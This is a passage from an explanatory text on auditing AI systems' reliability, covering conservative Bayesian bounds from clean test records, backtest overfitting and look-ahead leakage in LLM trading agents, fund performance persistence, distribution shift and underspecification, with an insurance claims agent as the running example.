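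Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, proposed a method that doesn't require a full prior. The auditor states only the beliefs they can defend, perhaps a single one such as "I am 99% sure that this system fails less than once in 2,000 uses". Many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the most pessimistic conclusion that any of them leads to. Anyone who accepts the stated belief and the assumptions about the testing can be sure that the result isn't too optimistic.

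In this example, before any testing, the worst prior puts the remaining 1% on a system that always fails, so the auditor must put the chance of failure on the next use at slightly over 1%. After just 50 clean uses, the figure drops to 0.057%, because a system that always fails can't have passed even one. It then falls very slowly towards 0.05%, the one-in-2,000 rate in the original statement. It never goes below that, however long the clean record, because the auditor never said that the system might be better.

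A later version of the method gives the confidence an auditor may have that the error rate is below some required limit. Suppose that the auditor of the claims agent needs it to be below $b$, which is 1 in 1,000. Beforehand, the auditor has confidence $\theta$ that the developer reached a stricter goal $\varepsilon$, which is 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts all the good agents exactly at $\varepsilon$, where they are least likely to produce a clean record, and all the bad ones just above $b$, where they are most likely to slip through. After $n$ clean claims, the auditor's confidence that the error rate is below $b$ is at least

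$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Confidence after 3,000 clean claims that it is below 1 in 1,000 | Clean claims needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 75% | 98% | 2,050 |
| 90% | 99% | 830 |

So good prior evidence can shorten testing, in this case from about 3,000 claims to 830, but a sceptical auditor needs more claims than the rule of three gives. The method also shows where the confidence came from. If the vendor's auditor needed 830 claims and the insurer's needed 5,710, they disagree about $\theta$ and can argue about the evidence for it.

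Prior confidence helps much less when the required error rate is close to the stated goal. If the insurer instead needed a rate below 1 in 5,000, an auditor who was 50% confident beforehand would be only 57% confident after the same 3,000 clean claims, because an agent that errs once in 5,000 claims would process 3,000 without an error more than half the time.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

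All of these numbers depend on the four ideal conditions, and each condition matters in a different way.

If the checkers catch only a fraction $d$ of serious errors, they see such errors at the rate $pd$, so the bound from a clean log rises to $p < 3/(nd)$. For 3,000 claims, the bound is 0.2% if they catch half of the errors and 1% if they catch one in ten. The log gives no bound on kinds of error the checkers cannot recognise. An auditor can estimate $d$ by planting known errors among the files and counting how many the checkers find. If a second review of the 3,000 claims finds one serious error that the checkers missed, the 95% bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

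A change in the mix of claims can weaken the evidence more. Suppose that 60 of the 3,000 claims concerned floods. Those 60 clean cases alone only support an error rate below 5% for flood claims. That hardly matters while floods make up 2% of the work. But if a wet winter raises their share to half, the record is compatible with an overall error rate of 2.5%, which is 25 times the original bound, even though the agent hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to work out a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

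If the system changes, it is safest to count only the cases since the last change, because even a repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one. If the vendor had replaced the model after claim 2,500, the insurer would have 500 relevant cases and a bound of 0.6%. The real agent changes with every note, so none of its 3,000 cases would count, and the insurer could not get a bound from them without a separate argument that the earlier evidence still applies.

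The remaining assumption is that the cases are independent. If a storm produces thirty nearly identical claims, the agent will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong. If the whole record consists of 100 such batches, the auditor effectively has 100 independent cases, and the bound is 3%.

Usually nobody knows how strongly the cases are linked. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to allow for this uncertainty. In the paper's model, the chance that a case fails may depend on whether the previous one did. The auditor states how confident they are that successive results are positively correlated, and the method again assumes the worst case consistent with that confidence.

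Salako and Zhao found that clean results can eventually lower an auditor's confidence. For example, an auditor might start out 75% confident that the claims agent errs at most once in 10,000 claims, and allow a 1% chance that its results are positively correlated. Under their model, the auditor's guaranteed confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 rises to about 97.5% after 5,500 clean claims, then falls to 79% after 30,000 and 34% after 50,000.

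A long record with no errors can be a reason for suspicion. An agent that errs once in 10,000 claims should make about five errors in 50,000. If auditors find none, other explanations become more likely. The test cases may all have been easy, or the checking procedure may be broken, and in either case an agent with a much higher error rate would have had the same clean record.

The fall is partly due to the method's pessimistic assumption that a good agent is no better than 1 in 10,000. An auditor who thought it might well be ten times better would have less reason for alarm. But even a very small doubt can greatly weaken the bound. Salako and Zhao consider a system that passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the auditor can be 99% confident that the system's failure rate is below about 1 in 21,000. If the auditor allows just a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated,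 the 99% bound becomes 1 in 10. More clean tests of the same kind can't remove this doubt. The auditor needs different evidence, for instance that the tests include hard cases and that the checkers would have noticed a failure.

A few failures can help the auditor. An isolated error shows that the tests could produce an error and that the checkers could detect it. If a long clean run follows, the auditor's confidence can approach certainty, although this may take many more cases.

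An error is only informative if someone records what it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that count failures without recording their type. In their example, a self-driving car's safety monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. The missing detail makes no difference when a log is completely clean, since there are no failures to classify.

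In one of the paper's scenarios, a monitor with a very long clean record fails once. Restoring 95% confidence in it then takes about a thousand times as many further clean decisions if the auditor knows the type of failure as it does if the log records only "one failure". Unless the auditor has grounds for assuming that even a good monitor sometimes makes each type of error, no number of clean decisions is enough. A sceptic can suppose that good monitors never make the error that just occurred, and conclude that this monitor isn't good.

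The less detailed calculation is misleading because it makes confidence look much easier to recover than it may be, so the insurer's log should distinguish a wrongful refusal from an overpayment. Salako and Muhammad assume throughout that somebody noticed each failure and that the label "failure" is correct, so their results don't cover errors that the checkers missed.

### What knowledge of the design can add

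Engineers can fairly reply that they judge a bridge by more than the number of lorries that have crossed it. They also know the theory behind its design, build it stronger than it needs to be, and have seen similar bridges stand for decades. They could argue that software auditors should use this sort of knowledge too.

Littlewood and Strigini agree that the auditor should use the developer's record with earlier systems, and they examine how much it can show. Suppose a developer's method has produced $n$ systems and all of them met their reliability target. If we start out knowing nothing about the method, the probability that the next system will also meet its target is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. With eight successes out of eight, that is 90%. This is far too weak to support a one-in-a-billion reliability claim, but it would be very useful for the claims agent, because 90% is the prior confidence that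 cut the required test from about 3,000 claims to 830.

The eight successes are hard to establish. To show that each earlier agent erred less than once in 10,000 claims, someone would have had to check about 30,000 of its decisions and find no errors. The earlier agents must also resemble the new one in the ways that determine its errors, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

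Design evidence is most useful when a system is simple enough that it might have no faults. A program that shuts down a reactor when one of a few readings crosses a limit could be perfect, and engineers can partly check this by proof. Salako and Zhao show that if an auditor is 70% confident that a system has no faults, and allows a 1% chance that its results are positively correlated, clean tests keep raising confidence towards a ceiling of nearly 99% instead of lowering it. This happens because a perfect system would pass any number of tests.

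In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is mostly evidence that a program has no bugs. Avoiding and removing bugs makes that more likely, but it does little to show whether a program that still has some will fail once in 1,000 uses or once in a million.

This is a serious limitation for a learned model. Salako and Zhao say that driving software built on machine learning cannot be expected to be free of faults. Salako and Muhammad go further and assume a minimum error rate for such systems. Their evidence includes a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which every detector made errors. A model trained on a finite number of examples only approximates the right answers, and nobody has a complete specification of a correct insurance decision that could be used to prove the model correct. The auditor of the claims agent therefore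 can't argue that the agent may be perfect. Careful training and good documentation may still raise $\theta$, but the best evidence of a learned model's error rate is test results, which have all the limits described above.

Sometimes it is better to rely on the system less. Bishop and colleagues describe such a case at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station licensed in the early 1990s. The reactor's emergency shutdown software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The reactor also had a simpler hardware backup. When engineers reviewed the safety case for the whole plant, they found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be good enough for the software, partly because they could claim higher reliability for the backup. Regulators accepted the less strict requirement, and extensive testing later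 supported it. An insurer could likewise have a person handle every payment above a certain amount. A record of 3,000 clean claims might then be enough for the agent's remaining work, even though the agent would be no more accurate.

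## Why do backtests overstate what a system will do?

An insurer that has never used the claims agent has no live decisions to review. The vendor can offer a backtest on old claims instead, which takes days rather than years and puts no money at risk. Backtesting is most developed in trading, where old prices are easy to get and the result of every decision can be measured in money. Researchers there have explained in some detail why systems tend to do better in backtests than in live trading.

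### How a trading backtest works

A strategy here means any procedure for deciding what to buy and sell, from a one-line rule to an AI agent. A backtest runs the strategy on past data one date at a time. On each date, a program gives the strategy the prices and news up to that point, records its orders, fills them at a price from the data and subtracts trading costs. The result is a series of simulated gains and losses.

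Traders usually summarise that series with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by its variability. The excess return is what the strategy earned above a safe investment such as government bills. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the excess return per period, and a year has $q$ periods, the annual Sharpe ratio is

$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}.$$

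A strategy that beats government bills by 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

A measured Sharpe ratio is an estimate, because luck affects any finite run of returns. If a strategy has no skill and its true ratio is zero, the estimate from $y$ years of data is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{y}$. For five years that is 0.45, so the strategy has about a 1.3% chance of showing a ratio of 1 or more. On its own, a ratio of 1 over five years would be fairly strong evidence of skill.

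### The best of many attempts

Developers usually adjust a strategy, rerun the backtest and keep the version that did best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how well the best of $N$ independent strategies should be expected to do in a backtest when none of them has any skill.

Multiplying each estimated ratio by $\sqrt{y}$ turns the $N$ estimates into $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the chance that one draw falls below $x$. The chance that all of them do is $\Phi(x)^N$, and for large $N$ this is close to a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for the largest of many draws. It has a location $a$ and a scale $b$:

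$$a = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right), \qquad b = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right) - a.$$

The mean of a Gumbel distribution is $a + \gamma b$, where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The expected maximum is therefore

$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right).$$

For 45 strategies, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.01 and 2.40, which gives an expected maximum of 2.24. Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$, which is also about 2.24, converts this to an annual Sharpe ratio. The best of 45 worthless strategies should therefore have a ratio of about 1 over five years.

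The same formula gives a minimum backtest length. To keep the expected best ratio among worthless strategies down to some level $SR^*$, the developer needs

$$y \approx \left(\frac{E[\max_N]}{SR^*}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{(SR^*)^2} \text{ years of data.}$$

| Independent strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data | Years needed to keep the expected best at 1 |
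|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

The required length grows slowly with the number of strategies tried, $N$, but a computer can try 10,000 strategies in an afternoon, and nobody can collect another ten years of data that quickly. Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient, because a longer backtest can still mislead. They mainly object that developers almost never report $N$. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a ratio of 1 is better than luck would produce.

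Error rates have the same problem. By the rule of three, an agent that errs on one claim in 100 has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 300 old claims. But if the vendor tried 45 versions of the agent's instructions, each with that error rate and erring independently, the chance that at least one version made no errors is 90%.

Real attempts usually overlap, so they amount to fewer independent attempts than their number suggests. In another example, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall for the best monthly trading rule. The winner had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the search put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at under 1%. By the formula above, the best of about 100 independent strategies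 would be expected to do as well.

Choosing the strategy with the best backtest can even be harmful. If every strategy has the same average return in the long run, one that did unusually well in the first half of the data must do worse than average in the second. When Bailey and colleagues built this constraint into their simulation, the strategies with the best backtests later lost the most.

### Correcting for the search

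The usual safeguard is to hold out part of the data, choose the strategy on the rest and test it once on the held-out part. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives several reasons why this often fails. If the data are public, the developer may have used the held-out part already. Even a careful developer knows roughly what markets did in those years. The strategy may also do well in a single held-out period by luck, and the method doesn't account for how many strategies the developer tried.

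Their alternative is to estimate how often the search picks a dud. They define the probability of backtest overfitting as the probability that the strategy with the best results on the data used for choosing falls below the median of all the candidates on other data. The calculation has five steps:

1. Put the returns of all $N$ strategies in a table, with a column for each strategy and a row for each day.
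2. Cut the table into an even number of equal blocks of consecutive days, such as 16.
3. Use eight blocks for choosing and the other eight for testing. There are 12,870 ways to do this, and the procedure goes through all of them.
4. Each time, find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the choosing half, and note its rank among all $N$ in the testing half.
5. Count how often the winner ranks below the median. That fraction is the estimate.

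If the search is worthless, the winner should rank in the lower half of the strategies about half the time when tested on the other half of the data. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when the estimated probability of such a low ranking exceeds 5%. In one of their examples it was 74%, and the winner lost money in about 78% of the testing halves, although it had made money in every choosing half. For a real investment strategy, the estimate was 4%, and the winner lost money in 3% of the testing halves. A low estimate doesn't guarantee a profit, because the winner may consistently do better than the other strategies and still lose money.

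To run this calculation, an auditor needs the dated returns of every strategy the developer tried, including the abandoned ones. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) introduced a measure of the same name that can work from summary figures. It sets a higher bar for the best strategy when the developer has tried more of them. It also allows for returns that are not normally distributed, such as those of a strategy that makes small gains for years and then loses a large sum.

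The bar is the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ worthless strategies should reach, given $s$, the standard deviation of the ratios across all the trials:

$$SR_0 = s \cdot E[\max\nolimits_N].$$

The second step gives the confidence that the winner's true ratio is above that bar:

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - g_3\,SR + \frac{g_4-1}{4}\,SR^2}}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of returns, and the ratios are per period instead of annual. The skewness $g_3$ is negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses. The kurtosis $g_4$ is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common.

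Suppose a developer tests 45 strategies over 1,250 trading days. Their annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45, and the best is 1.5. If none of the strategies had any skill, the best would still be expected to reach about 1.0 by luck, so 1.0 is the threshold. With normal returns, the confidence that the winner's true ratio is above the threshold is 87%, short of the usual 95%. With a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 20, it drops to 83%. If the developer had tried only this strategy, the threshold would be zero and the confidence with normal returns would be over 99.9%.

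*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists what the calculation needs from the developer: the length, skewness and kurtosis of the winner's returns, the spread of Sharpe ratios across the trials, and a defensible count of effectively independent trials. The count is difficult for language-model agents because their output varies from run to run. In the paper's example, a developer tests four prompts with three memory settings and runs each of the 12 combinations five times. Keeping the combination with the best average means choosing among 12 options, but keeping the best single run means choosing among as many as 60. An auditor can tell which happened only if the developer kept a log from the start.

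### When the system already knows the future

A backtest can also look good because of look-ahead leakage, in which information from after the decision reaches the system. Sometimes the cause is an ordinary mistake in the data. For example, companies often announce results just after the stock market closes at 4 p.m. A backtest that matches news to prices by date pairs a 4:05 headline with that day's closing price, so the strategy can buy at a price set before the news came out.

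Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much this mistake inflates returns, using US data from 2026 and a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. When Wang matched news by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang released each headline at the minute of publication and traded at the next morning's opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed.

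A language model may also have learned the outcomes of a backtest during training. Text from 2024 can include what happened to share prices in 2022, and filtering the model's inputs by date does not remove what it learned from that text. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how particular shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. For windows after the end of its training data, the correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero.

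A model can remember an outcome without using it. The model's forecasts were no better when Wang showed it the real company names than when the names were hidden. In 43 pairs of trading runs, agents that saw real names and dates earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but they also held more of the market, and Wang found no sign that they picked better shares. An auditor can't assume that the next model will give the same results.

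An insurer's backtest could leak in both ways. A closed claim's file may include an investigator's report that arrived months after the decision, and the model's training data may include news coverage of the storm or of a later fraud trial.

The obvious remedy is to test only on events after the model's training data end. That leaves only a short period to test, and as Xu and colleagues point out, auditors have only the vendor's word for the end date. If a model does worse after that date, the cause may be a change in the market rather than the loss of hindsight.

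Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove the memory while the model is answering. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score. Their method, FinCAD, calculates one set of scores, $M_{\text{data}}$, from the normal prompt with its financial data, and another, $M_{\text{recall}}$, from a prompt that contains no data and urges the model to recall what happened. The model then chooses its next word using

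$$(1+\alpha)\,M_{\text{data}} - \alpha\,M_{\text{recall}},$$

which counts against words that memory alone would favour. The strength $\alpha$ is higher for shares and dates on which the model is unusually confident without seeing any data.

Li and colleagues tested this on five fairly small models trading five well-known shares from 2010 to 2020. The correction cut the returns of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, by 45% on average. When trading Nvidia, the corrected model turned $100,000 into $237,000 instead of $1,089,000. The correction barely changed the model's results in 2025, after its training data ended.

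One would expect this pattern if the method removes hindsight. But someone who had held only Nvidia shares would have ended with $1,379,000, so the uncorrected model was far from trading with perfect foresight. The correction may also damage ordinary reasoning. It cut another model's score on a school mathematics test by 21 points, though most of the models lost little on average across five tests.

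A second experiment ranked 11 models by their 2010–2020 Sharpe ratios and compared that ranking with the one for 2025. The correction raised the average rank correlation from 0.779 to 0.846. Two simpler remedies lowered it instead, to 0.547 for hiding company names and to 0.482 for firmly instructing the models to ignore later events. Li and colleagues claim to remove only part of the bias, and they had one run per condition and a single later year for comparison. Their method also needs the model's word scores, which an auditor with black-box access may not get.

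### Skill or a rising market

Even without leakage, a strategy can earn money because it held shares while the market was rising. Wang's benchmark separates this from skill. Six small and mid-size language models from four vendors traded 56 large US companies during the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. After every fifth trading day, the models received prices and the headlines published before the close, and their orders were filled at the next opening price, with trading costs included. For each of 91 runs, Wang estimated how much of the return came from exposure to the whole market and to certain kinds of shares, such as those of fast-growing companies. The remainder, called alpha, is the part that could reflect skill.

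In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return, and no run had a statistically significant alpha. Wang also replaced each stock that an agent traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' real decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random ones, and decisions made without skill would rank at the 50th. One run per model was also too few to rank most of the models. Two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, and the gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was 8.7 points.

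A single run is a weak test of skill, because an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to stand out from the noise. The average alpha over all the runs is better evidence, and it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The choice of companies should also have helped the agents, since they are today's largest firms. Holding all 56 in equal amounts would have returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. The agents had one general prompt, no private data and no tools, so a better-equipped agent might still have an edge.

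Wang also tested the leakage check, which replays an agent's recorded answers on copies of the market in which everything after a cut-off day is random. If anything the agent saw before that day changes, information has leaked backwards. Wang planted 48 leaks, and the check missed 12 when the cut-off days were at fixed points in each period. This happened because a leak that lasts one evening only shows up if the cut-off falls on a day when the agent makes a decision. After Wang moved the cut-offs to those days, the check found all 48. An auditor who receives a clean leakage report could ask the developer to plant a leak and run the check again.

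### What developers report

Few published backtests document enough for an auditor to assess them. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on language models that trade, checking each for six things: when each piece of information became available; what the model might remember; how the researchers chose the assets; trading costs; how they picked the final version and how much repeated runs varied; and whether the results covered different market conditions. No paper fully documented any of the first five. Four papers covered different market conditions according to the review's text, but six did according to its table.

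Of the 16 papers to which the question of model memory applied, 11 did not address it. Xu and colleagues found no paper that calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio or a probability of backtest overfitting. Some developers also used hindsight. FinMem's developers chose the agent's attitude to risk by seeing which setting earned most in the test period. FinCon's developers picked shares from companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, although nobody could have known at the start which companies those would be. When other researchers reproduced a system called TradingAgents, costs reduced its Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

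The 18 papers are not a random sample, and poor documentation doesn't prove that a result is wrong. But a much larger survey, *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), also found basic gaps. Of the 80 trading systems it examined, only 50 had a description of how the test kept earlier and later data apart, and only 47 had an account of trading costs.

### Live trials

A live trial avoids look-ahead leakage because the future hasn't happened yet. Several public contests now let language models trade on prices and news as they arrive. Their main weakness is that they are short. LiveTradeBench, for example, ran for 50 trading days. Over that period, the Sharpe ratio of an agent with no skill has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so roughly one such agent in six would score above 2.2. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would need about 2.7 years to have an even chance of passing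 a test at 95% confidence, and its developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

Live trials can't be repeated either. Wang notes that each trading day happens once, so a model released next year can never trade the days on which this year's models competed. Live trials are also still subject to selection, because the top agent may have won by luck. If 45 agents without skill compete for a year, the best should show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2.

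"Live" tests also don't always involve real trades. According to Xu and colleagues, LiveTradeBench simulates its trades and leaves out fees, and another live project, DeepFund, also leaves out fees. A third, Agent Market Arena, covered two stocks and two cryptocurrencies over two months.

A compromise between a backtest and a live contest is to fix the strategy first and then test it on new data. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. They could not adjust the strategy afterwards or hide a bad result. A vendor could do the same by giving the auditor a sealed copy of its agent and stating in advance the claims it will be judged on.

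### Reactions that are missing from the record

A replay uses recorded prices, which don't respond to the system's orders. In a live market, a large buy order normally pushes the price up, so researchers have to assume how large that effect would have been. Wang's benchmark adds a cost equal to the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of the day's trading volume. If a stock typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume costs an extra 0.2%.

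This is reasonable for one small account, but vendors sell the same agent to many customers. If 25 of them placed that order on the same day, they would account for a quarter of the trading, and the formula might no longer hold. Copies of an agent are likely to act together, and different models may do so too. In Wang's study, all five actively trading models favoured shares with good news. Xu and colleagues suggest studying such effects in simulated markets, but someone would first have to check the simulated reactions against real ones.

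A backtest on old insurance claims can't show how people would have reacted to the agent's decisions. Each file records only what happened after the adjuster's decision. If the adjuster paid at once where the agent would have sent an inspector, nobody knows what the inspector would have found or whether the claimant would have dropped the claim.

### What a backtest can settle

Most of these errors make the system look better than it is, so bad results are more informative than good ones. If a strategy fails even though its developer picked the best of many versions and the model may have remembered the outcomes, there is little reason to expect it to do better in use. A good strategy can still fail a short backtest through bad luck, so the auditor has to check that the test was long enough to detect the edge the developer claimed. Similarly, if the claims agent pays forged invoices that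 human adjusters caught at the time, the insurer can reject the agent without a live trial.

Backtests are also good at showing how a system behaves, because the auditor can change one thing and replay the same days. Wang added an instruction to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when the market looked risky. The share of its money in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points on average, and it fell in all six pairs of runs. The effect on returns was too uncertain to tell whether the instruction helped or hurt. An insurer could likewise replay old claims to test whether its agent obeys a rule to refer every claim above $10,000 to a person, even if those claims can't show how much money the rule would save.

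## Why can a genuine track record stop being a guide?

A track record avoids the main weaknesses of a backtest because the system decided each case before anyone knew the outcome, and the people affected could react. Even so, a frozen system with a genuine record of success can do much worse later. The record may have been partly luck, or the world may have changed since.

### Lucky winners and missing losers

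An investment fund's good record can be a poor guide to its later performance. S&P Dow Jones Indices checks every year whether successful US funds stay successful. Its *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, followed 334 funds that invested in large companies and ranked in the top half of their category in 2021. Only 4.5% stayed in the top half in each of the next four years. If a coin toss had decided each fund's half every year, 6.25% would have stayed.

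Part of the explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency for ordinary results to follow extreme ones. A fund at the top of a ranking has usually had some luck as well as any skill, and only the skill is likely to last. Suppose that true skill varies between funds with a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$ percentage points a year, that luck varies independently each year with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, and that both are normally distributed. After $n$ years, the best estimate of a fund's future lead over its peers is its average past lead multiplied by

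$$r = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}.$$

If $\sigma_s$ is 1 and $\sigma_e$ is 5, then $r$ is one sixth after five years. We should expect a fund that beat its peers by 6 points a year to beat them by only 1 point a year afterwards, even if nothing about the fund changes. We would need 25 years of results to credit half of a fund's lead to skill. An insurer that picks the best of twenty claims agents by their live records should likewise expect that agent to do worse than its record, as with the best of many backtests.

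A track record can also mislead when the failures have dropped out of it. Among US share funds in the bottom quarter for the five years to 2020, 23% had closed or merged into other funds by the end of 2025, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. Anyone who looked only at funds still open in 2025 would miss many of the worst. Ganti and colleagues avoid this by ranking every fund that an investor could have chosen at the time. An auditor should likewise include every customer a vendor had at the start of the period, even those that later left. If 12 of 40 insurers dropped the claims agent after expensive mistakes, the results from the other 28 could all be genuine and still make the agent look far better than it is.

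In Ganti and colleagues' figures, 58% of the small-company funds in the top quarter for the five years to 2020 fell to the bottom quarter over the next five years, and only 3% stayed at the top. Luck would have spread them about evenly across the four quarters. A likelier explanation is that many funds kept the same style of investing and the market stopped rewarding it. Ganti and colleagues take the poor five-year persistence of large-company funds as evidence that success usually comes from luck rather than skill, but their figures don't clearly show this. None of the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there for the next four years, but chance alone would have kept fewer than one.

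Strong performance did persist in some fund categories. Among high-yield bond funds, which lend to riskier companies, 47% of the top quarter stayed there over the next five years, compared with the 25% expected by chance. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Canada Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, more funds than expected stayed in the top quarter for three years in five of seven Canadian categories.

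The result also depends on how missing funds are counted. Only 40% of the large-company funds in the top half for one five-year period were there again in the next, which is below the 50% expected by chance. That figure counts the quarter of the original winners that had closed, merged or changed style as failing to repeat. Among the rest, 53% repeated.

The figures show that buying last period's winners is usually a poor strategy. They don't show that managers lack skill, because luck would decide the ranks of equally good managers, however good they were. Funds also change managers and strategies, so they aren't frozen systems.

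### When the cases or the answers change

Distribution shift means that, since the auditor gathered the evidence, either the mix of cases has changed or the right answers to the same cases have. If $x$ is a case and $y$ is the right answer, the two parts are

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

The first factor is how often each kind of case arrives, and the second is how cases relate to answers. Suppose that the claims agent handles simple claims well and complex ones less well:

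| Period | Simple claims: share, accuracy | Complex claims: share, accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90%, 99% | 10%, 80% | 97.1% |
| Year 2 | 50%, 99% | 50%, 80% | 89.5% |
| Year 3 | 97%, 98% | 3%, 68% | 97.1% |

Overall accuracy falls by more than seven points between the first and second years, although the agent's accuracy on each kind of claim stays the same. In the third year, overall accuracy returns to its first-year level, but the agent has become less accurate on both kinds. An auditor who saw only the last column would suspect a decline in the second year and miss the real one in the third.

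When only the mix has changed, the auditor can correct for it by weighting each group's old accuracy by its new share. This works if the groups are narrow enough. "Complex claims" might mean disputed storm damage one year and fires in electric cars the next, and the old accuracy would then be a poor guide to the new cases.

No such correction works when the right answers change. Suppose a court rules that insurers must pay for a kind of flood damage they used to exclude. A claim with the same documents now has a different right answer, and a frozen agent will keep giving the old one. Old results can't reveal this, because the checkers marked them against the old answers.

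Changing relationships don't always ruin a model, however. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) examines intensive-care records from the Polish region of Silesia for 2010 to 2020. It distinguishes two kinds of drift. In level drift, overall risk rises or falls but each factor keeps its relative weight, so resetting the baseline corrects the model. In structural drift, the weights change and a new model is needed. Of 37 adjusted associations between a factor and death, 15 differed significantly between eras. A model built on earlier patients still ranked later ones about as well as before, partly because the changes offset one another. Its main fault was predicting too many deaths, which is level drift.

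### Equal scores, different models

An auditor may also be unable to tell from a good score which of many possible models they have. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but differ in other ways. The process then returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily.

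The simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the early data determine only that difference. A disease with $\beta = 1.3$ and $D = 1$ grows at 0.3 a day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 20$. Both fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak, the first would have about 3% of the population infected at once and the second about 58%.

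Neural networks have so many adjustable numbers that training can produce models that perform alike on familiar data but differently on new data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of how it would do on the pixelated ones.

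They found a similar pattern in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions, again differing only in their random starting point, gave more varied results on images from a camera type absent from the training data. Two of them gave almost equally well-calibrated risk estimates for the four familiar camera types but clearly different estimates for the new one.

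The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk had a different problem. The misleading pattern helped predict the recorded outcomes, so any model trained to match them was likely to learn it. With underspecification, two models trained the same way can score equally well on the usual test, yet one may fail later where the other succeeds. Suppose one claims agent checks whether an invoice matches the damage, while another checks whether it comes from a familiar builder. If every honest invoice in past claims came from a familiar builder and every forgery from an unknown one, both agents would have the same track record. But the second would refuse honest claims with invoices from a new builder.

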